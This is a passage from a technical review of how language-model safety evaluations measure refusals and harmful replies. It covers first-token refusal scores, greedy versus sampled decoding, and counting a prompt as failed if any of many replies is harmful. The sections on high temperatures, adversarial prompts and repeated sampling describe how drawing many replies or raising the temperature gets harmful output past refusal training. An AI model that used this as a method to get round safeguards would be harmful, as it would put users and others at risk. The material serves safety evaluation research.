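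Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compare the refusal tokens with a second list of tokens that suggest compliance, and ignore all other tokens. If the refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.02 and the compliance tokens 0.01, the score is log(0.02/0.01), or 0.69, which points towards refusal. The first formula gives −3.9, because 98% of replies would start with something other than a refusal token. As with answer letters, a ratio between two small probabilities can hide how rarely the model would write either.

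### What researchers use it for

Arditi and colleagues write that the most accurate way to detect a refusal is to generate the full reply and assess it. They use the log-odds instead because their search for a pattern inside the network that controls refusal requires a huge number of checks. There is one candidate pattern for every combination of layer and token position, and they test each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. With 32 layers and five positions, for example, there would be 160 candidates and over 10,000 checks. The log-odds need one pass through the network for each check, whereas a written reply could need up to 512.

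They also use the log-odds to clean their data by dropping harmful prompts with a negative value and harmless prompts with a positive one. This is reasonable when the aim is to study clear refusals, but it removes the prompts on which the score is most likely to be wrong, so accuracy measured on the remaining prompts would overstate how well the score predicts refusal.

Researchers can also use a reply's first words to measure the effect of training. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) took one training step on each of 200 examples and measured how each step changed the log-probability of "I can't" as an opening. However, they had added "I can't provide this." to the start of the refusals in their training examples to match the words they were scoring. Training on those examples can raise that log-probability by teaching the model the phrase, without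 making it refuse more requests.

### How well it predicts full replies

The probabilities of a reply's first token differ clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025), in *SDialog*, measured them for Llama-3 8B Instruct. "I" had an average probability of 0.95 on harmful prompts, while the most probable token on harmless prompts was "Here", with an average of 0.26.

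That comparison doesn't show whether the score can pick out the harmful prompts that a model will answer, which it must do to be useful in a safety test. Checking this requires labels for the written replies.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that the first token usually distinguished refusals from other replies to open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers collected 10 replies per question from Llama-3.1-8B and 8 from Qwen3-8B. They used "I" as the refusal token for Llama, and "I" or "As" for Qwen. In both models, these tokens began the large majority of refusals and almost none of the other replies. Llama's other replies most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%).

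Habibi and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They had the model reply to 11,000 prompts, half harmful, and labelled 3,516 of the replies as refusals. About 88% of the refusals opened with "I can't", according to the paper. They then tested how well the log-probability of this opening separated refused prompts from answered ones. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, was 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score therefore put almost one pair in four in the wrong order.

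Simply predicting that the model will refuse every harmful prompt and no harmless ones, without looking at its output, might work better. The model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones, so this method would get an AUROC of about 0.85 on the full set. The comparison is rough because the 0.764 comes from a smaller, balanced sample that may have had a different mix of prompts.

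Habibi and colleagues also report a surprisingly low log-probability for "I can't", even on prompts that the model refused. Their fitted cut-offs were around −28, a probability below one in a trillion, but a model that starts most of its refusals with "I can't" should give that opening a substantial probability on those prompts. This may be because the prompts had a slightly different format when the software read the probabilities. If so, 0.764 understates what the method can do. An evaluator can catch such problems by checking that the average probability of an opening roughly matches how often it appears in sampled replies.

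### Detecting harmful prompts

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison of first-token logits with sampled replies in *Toxicity Detection for Free*. They wanted to detect harmful prompts with little extra computation by using the response of a model that was going to process them anyway. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from a set of real conversations and sampled 100 replies to each from Llama-2. They estimated each prompt's refusal rate as the share of replies that started with a refusal phrase, then compared this rate with the logit of a single token at the first position of the reply.

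The table shows how well each measure separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The last column is the share of harmful prompts detected when at most 1% of harmless prompts cause a false alarm.

| Measure | Best accuracy | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, 1 reply | 78.0% | 0% |
| Refusal rate, 10 replies | 81.0% | 0% |
| Refusal rate, 100 replies | 80.5% | 0% |
| Logit of "Sorry" | 81.0% | 9% |
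| Logit of "Cannot" | 75.5% | 13% |
| Logit of "I" | 78.5% | 31% |

The sampled rates fail in the last column because the model appears to have refused some harmless prompts in all 100 replies. No cut-off can exclude those prompts without also excluding the harmful prompts that the model always refused. When refusal rates are all close to 100%, a logit has an advantage over sampling because it can still rank the prompts.

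The table doesn't show that logits measure refusal better than sampling does. Even a perfect measure of refusal would misclassify some prompts as harmful or harmless, because the model refuses some harmless prompts and answers some harmful ones.

Hu and colleagues also compared the two methods directly by splitting the prompts at the median refusal rate and again at the median logit of "Sorry". The two splits agreed on 86% of the prompts, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated measures. Yet Hu and colleagues describe the correlation between the logit and the refusal rate as weak. The logit therefore indicates whether a prompt's refusal rate is probably above or below the median, but it is a poor estimate of the rate itself.

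The final detector, MULI, combines many first-token scores using weights learned from 5,082 labelled prompts. With false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts, it detected 42.5% of the harmful ones in the full test set. The logit of "Cannot" detected 8.3%, and LlamaGuard, a separate classifier, detected 5.3%. When the researchers trained MULI on prompts from a different source, its detection rate dropped to 33.4%.

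A version built on GPT-2, a 2019 model that predates refusal training, still detected 9.4%. First-token scores must therefore reflect a prompt's topic as well as the model's tendency to refuse it. Detection worked better with models that resisted harmful requests more strongly, so refusal training evidently helps. But a method that detects harmful prompts well may not predict refusals well.

### Choosing the tokens

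"I" is in the refusal set for all five model families that Arditi and colleagues studied, although helpful replies can start with it too. In ten refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines, "sorry" is the third token, and the word that states the refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh. (At high temperature, an unlikely draw at any of these positions can also change the outcome.)

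The overlap in openings matters most when refusals are rare, as in a test of whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. The model that Habibi and colleagues tested refused about 12 in every 1,000 harmless prompts. If it also started 2% of its helpful replies with "I", about 20 helpful replies per 1,000 prompts would open like refusals. Most of the replies counted as refusals would then be helpful answers.

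Longer phrases are more specific. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a set of phrases that includes "I cannot", "I'm not able" and "It is not ethical". This avoids counting "I'm happy to help" as a refusal, but misses refusals that start any other way. The set also includes "No,", which is the correct start to many harmless answers, such as a reply to someone asking whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. An evaluator who adds up phrases also has to make sure that none is the beginning of another, or the sum will count some replies twice.

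The tokens that indicate a refusal depend on the model. Weng and colleagues derived token lists from the first eight tokens of about 290 labelled replies per model. The three tokens most typical of refusals were "I", "cannot" and "instructions" in Qwen3-8B, and "I", "or" and "'m" in the larger Qwen3-14B. They then repeated their main analyses with four different token lists. Most patterns held, but their sizes changed a lot. In Qwen3-8B, one rise in the refusal signal ranged from 10 to 25 depending on the list. Refusal scores from papers that use different lists are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

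Developers can train a model to write a special marker before every refusal. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) explains that the probability of this marker then serves as the refusal score, and that the developer can adjust how often the model refuses by changing the cut-off for that score. External evaluators can use this method only if the developer has trained the model this way.

### Replies that change course

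A reply can start politely and refuse later, or apologise and then provide what the user asked for. Classifying replies by their first token gets both cases wrong. Little direct evidence shows how often this happens. In the hazardous-knowledge test, almost none of the replies that answered the question began with a refusal token, so apologies followed by compliance must have been rare there. Requests for stories, opinions or advice may well produce more of them.

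The comparison by Hu and colleagues can't detect this failure, because both of their methods identified refusals from the opening words. If a reply started with "Sorry" and then complied, both would tend to count it as a refusal. Habibi and colleagues labelled full replies, with separate categories for partial refusals and for compliance with a disclaimer, so some of the errors in their test may come from such replies.

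A change in the score doesn't always change the replies either. While a model processed each of 100 harmless prompts, Weng and colleagues replaced some of its internal signals with those from a harmful prompt, then had a judge label the replies. Without reasoning, Gemma4-12B's refusals rose from 14 to 58, but Qwen3.5-9B's stayed at 29 even though its score shifted by more than chance would explain. A small change in probability can look large in log-odds. For example, a rise from −6.9 to −4.6 moves the probability of a refusal opening from 0.1% to only 1%, which would be hard to notice in 100 replies.

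When a model reasons before replying, the score has to be read at a different position, because the first token after the prompt belongs to the reasoning. In six such models, Weng and colleagues measured how much more strongly one type of network layer favoured refusal tokens on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The difference stayed small at three points during the reasoning and jumped just before the first visible word of the answer. An evaluator therefore has to let the model write its reasoning before reading the score there. Generating the reasoning removes much of the saving in computation, and the score applies only to that piece of reasoning, which the provider may not reveal.

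### Harm in the remaining replies

Even a score that predicted refusals perfectly would not measure how harmful the model's other replies are. The invented model with three possible opening words refused 70% of the time, and 40% of its other replies were harmful, so its harm probability was 12%. If only 5% of those other replies were harmful, because most contained safe general advice, the harm probability would be 1.5%, but the refusal log-odds would still be 0.85.

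A model that no longer tends to refuse might write dangerous instructions or incoherent text, and the refusal log-odds could be the same in both cases. Arditi and colleagues therefore measure refusal and harmfulness separately in their main results. They generate greedy replies, search them for refusal phrases, and use a classifier to label each reply as safe or unsafe.

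## Does greedy decoding change the average rate of harmful answers?

Evaluators who judge written replies, as Arditi and colleagues do, must choose how the model generates them. This section compares the two options that need the least computation, one greedy reply or one sampled reply per prompt.

A greedy test misses harm on prompts that a model usually refuses, as in the earlier example of two models with a 5% harm rate. It also overstates harm on prompts that usually get a harmful reply, because a prompt that gets one 95% of the time counts as 1 instead of 0.95. Whether these errors cancel out depends on the prompts, the model and the temperature.

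### How greedy decoding became the usual choice

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes greedy decoding as convenient, deterministic and the dominant setup in research on whether safety training withstands adversarial prompts. Several well-known methods in that field search for one adversarial prompt and then test it with a single greedy reply.

Version 0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, used a temperature of 0.01 to make replies less variable. This is almost the same as greedy decoding, because even if two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a temperature of 0.01 raises the first to 0.98. The benchmark's developers listed the setting as a limitation, because models might give more unsafe replies at a higher temperature.

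Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) quote that caveat in *SORRY-Bench* when explaining why their benchmark samples replies at temperature 0.7. They argue that commercial chat services sample by default and that 0.7 was common in earlier work. They also mention TrustLLM, a benchmark that uses temperature 1 for writing tasks, partly to capture worse cases. They think no single temperature is best, since a low one makes results easier to reproduce and a higher one may be closer to real use.

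### Temperature 0 against temperature 0.7

SORRY-Bench contains 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from fraud to legal advice. A judge model labels each reply as fulfilling or refusing the request. A reply that begins with an apology but then gives the requested content counts as fulfilling it. The judge's labels agree with human labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

Xie and colleagues sampled one reply per request at temperature 0.7 for their main results, then tested six of the models again with greedy decoding.

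| Model | Fulfilled at temperature 0.7 | Fulfilled with greedy decoding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 35% | 36% | +1 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 18% | 21% | +3 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 32% | 37% | +5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 67% | 65% | −2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 65% | −3 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding has no significant impact on refusals, but they don't report a statistical test. The differences average less than one point across the models, which supports their conclusion for the group, but the support is weaker for a single model. Vicuna's difference of five points corresponds to about 22 requests. If 60 requests received different labels in the two runs, and changes in either direction were equally likely, the net difference would have a standard deviation of √60, or about 8 requests. Chance alone would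 then be unlikely to produce a difference of 22.

However, another table in the same paper gives Vicuna's rate at temperature 0.7 as 35%, which would cut the difference to two points. The two figures may come from separate sampled runs. With 440 requests and a rate near one third, random sampling alone can make the rate vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points, the maximum occurring only if every request has the same chance of being fulfilled. Xie and colleagues repeated the sampled test three times on 26 open-weight models and found little variation between runs.

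Greedy decoding gave a slightly higher rate of harmful answers than sampling at 0.7 in four of the six models, including all three with the lowest rates. Critics of greedy decoding would expect it to make models look safer, but these results show no sign of that.

Other settings changed the rate of harmful answers much more. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that stressed safety cut the rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22% to 9%. Leaving out the markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends raised the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14% to 44%. At least for models like these, from 2023 and 2024, getting the system prompt or turn markers wrong will distort the score far more than picking the wrong temperature between 0 and 0.7.

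### Individual labels change more than the average

The average can stay stable even when many individual labels change. In addition to the repeated runs at temperature 0 described earlier, Larsen measured label changes at three higher temperatures. The prompts were plain harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The table gives the share of prompts that received at least two different labels in five runs at the same temperature.

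| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Much of the increase comes between temperatures of 0 and 0.3, because even a low temperature lets the model sometimes choose the less likely of two openings with similar probabilities. If a refusal opening has a probability of 0.6 and a compliant one 0.4, a temperature of 0.3 only shifts these to 0.79 and 0.21.

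Over all 20 runs per prompt, between 18.4% and 27.7% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. The average over the models was 24.9% under the three-way scheme. Many of the label changes involved Larsen's middle label for partial answers. The average falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

The rate of full compliance did not rise with the label changes. It was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%, compared with about 6% across all four temperatures). Larsen suggests that some replies at temperature 1 may have been too incoherent to help anyone, in which case the drop wouldn't mean the model had become safer.

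### How changes in both directions cancel out

The effect of sampling on the average depends on three quantities. Let g be the share of prompts with a harmful greedy reply. Let a be the chance that a sampled reply is harmful when the greedy reply was harmless, and b the chance that a sampled reply is harmless when the greedy reply was harmful. Then

average harm rate − greedy harm rate = (1 − g) × a − g × b

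Suppose g is 10%, a is 2% and b is 18%. Sampling changes the answer from harmless to harmful on 1.8% of prompts and from harmful to harmless on another 1.8%. The average rate of harmful answers stays at 10%, although 3.6% of the labels have changed.

When g is small, the two terms balance only if b is much larger than a. That is often realistic, because a prompt with a harmful greedy reply may be one that a well-trained model only just fails to refuse. As g approaches zero, though, there are few harmful greedy replies for sampling to make harmless. In the tail-risk study described earlier, most models gave harmful greedy replies to fewer than 1.6% of requests. Even if half of those replies became harmless under sampling, the average would fall by less than 0.8 points, and any harm that sampling added on other requests would offset that fall. A greedy test is therefore most likely to understate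 harm in the models that look safest.

The models in SORRY-Bench had harmful-answer rates between 21% and 65% under greedy decoding, so their rates could have risen or fallen substantially. Their results provide little evidence about a model with a greedy rate near zero.

### Refusals at very high temperatures

Some users set the temperature above 1 to get more varied creative writing. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* proposes a way to preserve refusals at such settings, and it also tested models without any protection. The researchers gave seven models 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. For each prompt, they collected one greedy reply and ten sampled replies at each of three temperatures, all limited to 128 tokens. Three judge models voted on each reply, and a separate program flagged incoherent text.

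The table covers the 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, half harmful and half harmless. It shows how many of the model's greedy refusals remained coherent refusals under sampling.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.8% | 94.2% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.6% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.1% | 95.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 98.1% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
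| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.1% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 98.6% | 92.0% |

Sampling lost about 2% of refusals on average at temperature 1 and about 7% at temperature 2. Over all three prompt sets, the average loss at temperature 2 was about 8%.

A lost refusal is not always a harmful reply, because incoherent replies are also counted as losses and some of the original refusals were of harmless prompts. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, refused 128 of the 200 prompts, although only 100 were harmful.

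The researchers also looked at prompts for which the greedy reply was neither a refusal nor harmful. At temperature 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the sampled replies were harmful, depending on the model. At rates this low, a fair number of the replies counted as harmful could be judging errors. The main risk of very high temperatures is therefore that they turn refusals into harmful answers, since they seldom turn harmless answers into harmful ones.

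Both measurements count only changes for the worse, which correspond to a in the formula. Results for Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 plain prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset suggest that changes for the better occur too. When the temperature went from 1.0 to 1.5, the share of greedy refusals that survived fell from 98.5% to 97.5%. Yet the share of all replies that did the right thing, by refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, rose from 83.8% to 84.3%. Some replies to other prompts must have improved by more than enough to make up for the lost refusals. (These may include harmless prompts that the model stopped refusing, so the result doesn't show that the harm rate stayed level.)

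### A sharper rise on adversarial prompts

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that sampling raises the harm rate. Its training method, PreSafe, teaches reasoning models to refuse harmful requests before they start reasoning. The researchers varied the temperature, top-p and top-k for two PreSafe-trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

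The models generally failed to refuse a larger share of harmful requests as decoding became more random, and temperature had the largest effect. On a subset of WildJailbreak, the share rose steeply for both models above a temperature of 0.8. On StrongReject, a set of 313 requests that violate usage policies, the 8-billion-parameter model was more robust than the other model.

Chen and colleagues present these results as curves, and they tested only two models, both of which had just gone through an experimental form of safety training. Their judge for this test, GPT-4o-mini, also tended to over-flag harm. When they compared four candidate judges with the group's majority verdict, only 76.8% of the replies that GPT-4o-mini flagged were harmful by that verdict. Over-flagging inflates the harm rate at every temperature, and it could also exaggerate the rise if more random replies are harder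 to judge.

### What could reconcile these results

The studies cover different temperatures, and the effect of temperature is very uneven. In an invented example, a test has 100 harmful prompts, and the model starts each reply with either a refusal or a harmful answer and then sticks to it. At temperature 1, the chance of a refusal is 0.99 for 90 clear-cut prompts, 0.6 for five borderline prompts and 0.4 for another five.

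| | Greedy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, 90 clear-cut prompts | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Chance of harm, 5 prompts just inside the boundary | 0% | 36% | 40% | 45% |
| Chance of harm, 5 prompts just outside it | 100% | 64% | 60% | 55% |
| Average harm rate | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 13.2% |

At temperature 0.7, nearly four of the 100 labels would differ from the greedy ones in a typical run, but the average barely moves because the changes on borderline prompts offset each other. At temperature 2, the average rises because there are so many clear-cut prompts and each now has a 9% chance of a harmful reply. The evidence broadly matches this pattern. SORRY-Bench found small differences up to 0.7, Larsen found many label changes up to 1.0, and refusals weakened noticeably by 2.0.

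Cutting off the tail of the distribution delays the effect of raising the temperature. With top-p at 0.95, a harmful opening with a probability of 1% at temperature 1 would be removed. At temperature 2, its probability would rise to 9% and it would be kept. A study that reports only the temperature therefore omits a setting that can determine whether a harmful opening could ever be sampled instead of a refusal. Larsen used no cut-off, while *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used the default or recommended settings for six of its seven models, with top-p at 0.8 or 0.95.

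The effect also depends on how close the prompts are to the boundary. In Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of their 20 replies had the same label. The figure was 22% for hacking and zero for self-harm. A benchmark with many copyright requests would show frequent label changes at any temperature above zero, while one made up of blatantly harmful requests would show few.

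Adversarial wording can move prompts across a whole test closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance. Suppose it lowers the chance of a refusal at temperature 1 from 0.99 to 0.9 on most prompts. The chance of harm on those prompts would then be zero with greedy decoding, 2.5% at temperature 0.6, 6% at 0.8 and 10% at 1.0. This is a clear rise over a range of temperatures that hardly affects plain prompts. It may explain why two studies using WildJailbreak seem to disagree. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used only the dataset's plain prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues describe their subset as potent jailbreak attacks. At the standard temperature of 0.6, their trained models failed to refuse 14.0% to 24.8% of the prompts in that subset, compared with 2.9% to 7.1% of those in StrongReject.

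Incoherent text can raise or lower the measured rate of harmful answers, depending on the scoring rule. Larsen's judge labels a reply as compliance only if it gives real help with the request, so nonsense counts as safe. Chen and colleagues count every reply except a refusal as a failure, which makes nonsense count as harmful. If replies become less coherent at temperature 1, Larsen's compliance rate could therefore fall while Chen and colleagues' failure rate rises, even if real harm stayed the same.

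With the usual top-p setting of 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B wrote incoherent text in 70.5% of replies at temperature 1.5 and in nearly all of them at 2.0. The researchers had to switch this model to a different method of excluding unlikely tokens to study its refusals.

Searching for refusal phrases would also be misleading at high temperatures. For prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43% of its replies sampled at temperature 2 departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. But the judges found that the model lost fewer than 7% of its refusals on prompts from the same source, so most of the replies with unfamiliar openings must still have been refusals.

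Even good judge models can disagree by more than the difference between decoding methods. In Larsen's study, two judge models labelled the same 35,005 replies from two of the four tested models. One labelled 5.6% of the replies as full compliance and the other 8.3%. That gap is as large as most of the differences between greedy decoding and temperature 0.7 in SORRY-Bench.

### Realism and comparability

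Beyer and colleagues object to testing only with greedy decoding because chatbots sample their replies, so the test measures a setting that few users encounter. They cite earlier work in which models that seemed robust under greedy decoding still produced harmful content in a significant fraction of sampled replies. They add that an attack prompt that works under greedy decoding may not work reliably against a deployed model. They recommend sampling several replies under realistic conditions and judging each separately.

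In defence of greedy decoding, a fixed setting makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. There is also no single realistic setting to put in its place, because developers recommend different ones. Qwen2.5-7B's default top-p is 0.8 and that of the Gemma 4 models is 0.95. If every model ran at its own defaults, a developer could improve a safety score by shipping a lower top-p, without changing the model. (Users who kept the default would benefit, but those who changed it would not.)

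This defence is a reason to fix the settings, but the temperature need not be zero. SORRY-Bench's results at a temperature of 0.7 were also stable from run to run, since random draws largely average out over 440 requests. Fixing the temperature is also not enough to make results comparable. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one Llama model under several reasonable choices of prompt formatting, numerical precision and permitted tokens, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

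For plain requests and temperatures up to about 0.7, the evidence suggests that greedy decoding usually shifts the average rate of harmful answers by no more than a few percentage points, in either direction. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison between models with substantial harm rates, but not for a model whose greedy rate is close to zero, for adversarial prompts, or for a product that runs at temperature 1 or above. No study here tested a leading commercial model at several temperatures, so the shift may not be as small for those models.

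An evaluator can check the effect by adding one sampled reply per prompt at the product's settings. This takes roughly twice as much work as a greedy test alone, but still much less than most alternatives. The evaluator should report both averages and the number of labels that changed in each direction, and count incoherent replies separately from refusals and harmful answers.

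## How does the number of answers per prompt change the score?

Replacing the greedy reply with one sampled reply usually changes the average harm rate by only a few percentage points. Sampling many replies per prompt can change a published score far more, because many tests then count a prompt as a failure if any reply is harmful. That score depends on the number of replies as well as on the model.

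### Deriving the at-least-one rate

If each reply is harmful with probability q, then K independent replies are all harmless with probability (1 − q)ᴷ. The probability that at least one is harmful is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful (q = 1%). The chance that the same model gives at least one harmful reply is about 60% with 90 replies and 98% with 400.

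Replies are independent if the software starts again from the same prompt each time and makes new random draws. The formula doesn't cover a user who rewords the request after each refusal, or who asks again in the same conversation, where the model's input includes its earlier replies.

To score a whole test, the evaluator must apply the formula to each prompt and then average the results. If there is more than one reply per prompt, averaging the probabilities before applying the formula gives a score that is too high, sometimes far too high, unless every prompt has the same q.

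### Two models with the same average

Suppose a test samples several replies to each of 100 prompts. As in the earlier comparison, one model's harm is concentrated and the other's is evenly spread. Model A always gives a harmful reply to one prompt and never to the other 99. Each sampled reply from Model B has a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever the prompt, but its greedy replies are always harmless.

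| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy replies that are harmful | 1% | 0% |
| Average harm rate | 1% | 1% |
| At-least-one rate, 10 replies per prompt | 1% | 9.6% |
| At-least-one rate, 100 replies per prompt | 1% | 63.4% |
| At-least-one rate, 500 replies per prompt | 1% | 99.3% |

As before, the greedy score, which covers only default replies, detects the concentrated harm and misses the spread-out harm.

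The average harm rate measures how much harmful text a model would produce in ordinary use. If users send each prompt equally often and receive a million replies, about 10,000 will be harmful with either model. This rate doesn't depend on K, and a company needs it to estimate how many harmful replies it will send out.

The at-least-one rate with K = 100 is the share of prompts for which someone who asked 100 times would get a harmful reply. They would get one for a single prompt on Model A and for about 63 prompts on Model B. This rate is the relevant one if a single harmful reply causes most of the harm, as with instructions that a user can save and reuse.

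These two models are the extremes. For a given average harm rate, the at-least-one rate is lowest when some prompts always produce harmful replies and the rest never do, and highest when every prompt is equally likely to produce one. With 100 replies per prompt, any model with an average harm rate of 1% would therefore score between 1% and 63.4%.

Changing the decoding settings can move a real model from one end of this range towards the other. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful prompts, drawing 49 replies per prompt under each of 49 decoding settings. The average harm rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the at-least-one rate over 49 replies rose with temperature, top-k and top-p.

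As the replies became more random, the probability of a harmful reply fell for many prompts but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. These changes cancelled out in the average but raised the at-least-one rate, because a prompt that goes from 0% to 2% gains 63 points over 49 replies, while one that drops from 90% to 70% loses practically nothing. For this part of their argument, Chouldechova and colleagues assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If more random text also led to more false alarms, they would explain some of the rise.

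### When three replies seem to be enough

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, drew far fewer replies, between one and five per prompt, from four small models. They used JailbreakBench prompts and counted a prompt as a failure if any reply was harmful. The failure rate rose with the number of replies, and much of the rise came by about the third. They recommend three replies per prompt as a balance between computation and coverage.

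This is reasonable advice for finding prompts that a model often gets wrong. If a prompt leads to a harmful reply half the time, the chance of seeing at least one is 50% with one reply, 88% with three and 97% with five, so the curve soon flattens. If it leads to a harmful reply 1% of the time, the chances are 1.0%, 3.0% and 4.9%, which is almost a straight line. A curve that flattens by the fifth reply therefore shows that the test has found most of the frequent failures, but it gives little information about rare ones.

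The results for the safer models are also very uncertain. With three replies per prompt, Gemma's failure rate was about 2%, and the analysis of its harmful outputs covered only four. Luo and Gowda labelled the replies with simple rules that looked for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like content. Some of the rise could therefore come from labelling errors, which also accumulate with more replies.

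### One hundred replies to each of 50 requests

Nguyen and colleagues drew many more replies per prompt, 100 for each of 50 harmful requests. They sent the requests, with the wording unchanged, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models.

They used three automatic judges. The first was a keyword rule that counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as harmful. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of replies. The strictest was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the scoring instructions of the StrongREJECT benchmark. It recorded whether a reply refused (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rated how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it was, each from 1 to 5. The published instructions combine these into

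score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as harmful. A reply that didn't refuse and got 3 for both qualities would score exactly 0.5 and narrowly miss the threshold. One of the researchers also read through the replies.

| Judge | One reply per request | 100 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Strict judge model | 0% | 50% |
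| Informal manual review | not reported | about 42% |

The strict judge's scores of 0% with one reply per request and 50% with 100 replies are compatible. If every reply had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, about half of the requests would get at least one harmful reply in 100, but a test of 50 single replies would have a 70% chance of finding none. The average harm rate could be higher than 0.7% if the harm was concentrated on fewer requests, but an average above about 6% would make a 0% single-reply result unlikely.

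Nguyen and colleagues take the result as a sign that safety training may make harmful replies improbable without ruling them out. They don't establish how much of the rise comes from real harmful help and how much from incoherent text that a judge wrongly counts as harmful. In the manual review, the reviewer found a harmful reply for about 21 of the 50 requests, which suggests that much of the rise is real. But the reviewer had no written criteria, and the researchers describe the figure as an informal observation. They also tested only one small, old model and didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary.

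### How repeated sampling multiplies judge errors

All three automatic judges agreed when there was one reply per request, but with 100 replies their scores ranged from 50% to 100%. Some of the disagreement reflects different definitions of harm, since a reply can avoid every refusal phrase without helping anyone. For example, some replies mixed words from the request into incoherent text, and the keyword rule counts these as successes.

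Taking the worst of many replies makes these mistakes matter much more, because one false alarm is enough to fail the prompt. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K harmless replies is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. The table applies this formula to a model that never gives a harmful reply.

| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 1 reply | 10 replies | 50 replies | 100 replies |
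|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

The 39.5% figure is Nguyen and colleagues' own illustration. In the last column of the same row, a perfectly safe model gets the same score as Model B in the earlier example. A judge with a 1% false alarm rate would be nearly useless for measuring an at-least-one rate over 100 replies, although it would be excellent for measuring the average harm rate, where it would add at most one percentage point however many replies the evaluator drew.

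Very small error rates could explain the gaps in the experiment. Suppose the manual review was right about which 21 requests had a harmful reply, and the strict judge flagged those and four others. A false alarm rate of only 0.15% per reply would be enough to produce four wrong flags among the remaining 29 requests. For the keyword rule to flag all 29, a rate of about 4% would be enough. (This assumes that each judge saw all 100 replies. The paper's description leaves open whether the strict judge did, or whether another model first picked one reply for it.)

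The scoring instructions also tell the judge to choose the higher rating when it is unsure. In a test with one reply per prompt, this would raise some borderline scores. When the evaluator keeps the highest of 100 scores for each prompt, one of the kept scores probably comes from a borderline reply that the judge rounded up.

Judge errors are not fully independent. A judge might flag nearly every reply to a request that contains an alarming word and make few mistakes elsewhere. Its errors would be concentrated on certain prompts, like Model A's harmful replies, so drawing more replies would add few new false alarms. The table therefore gives the worst case for a given error rate.

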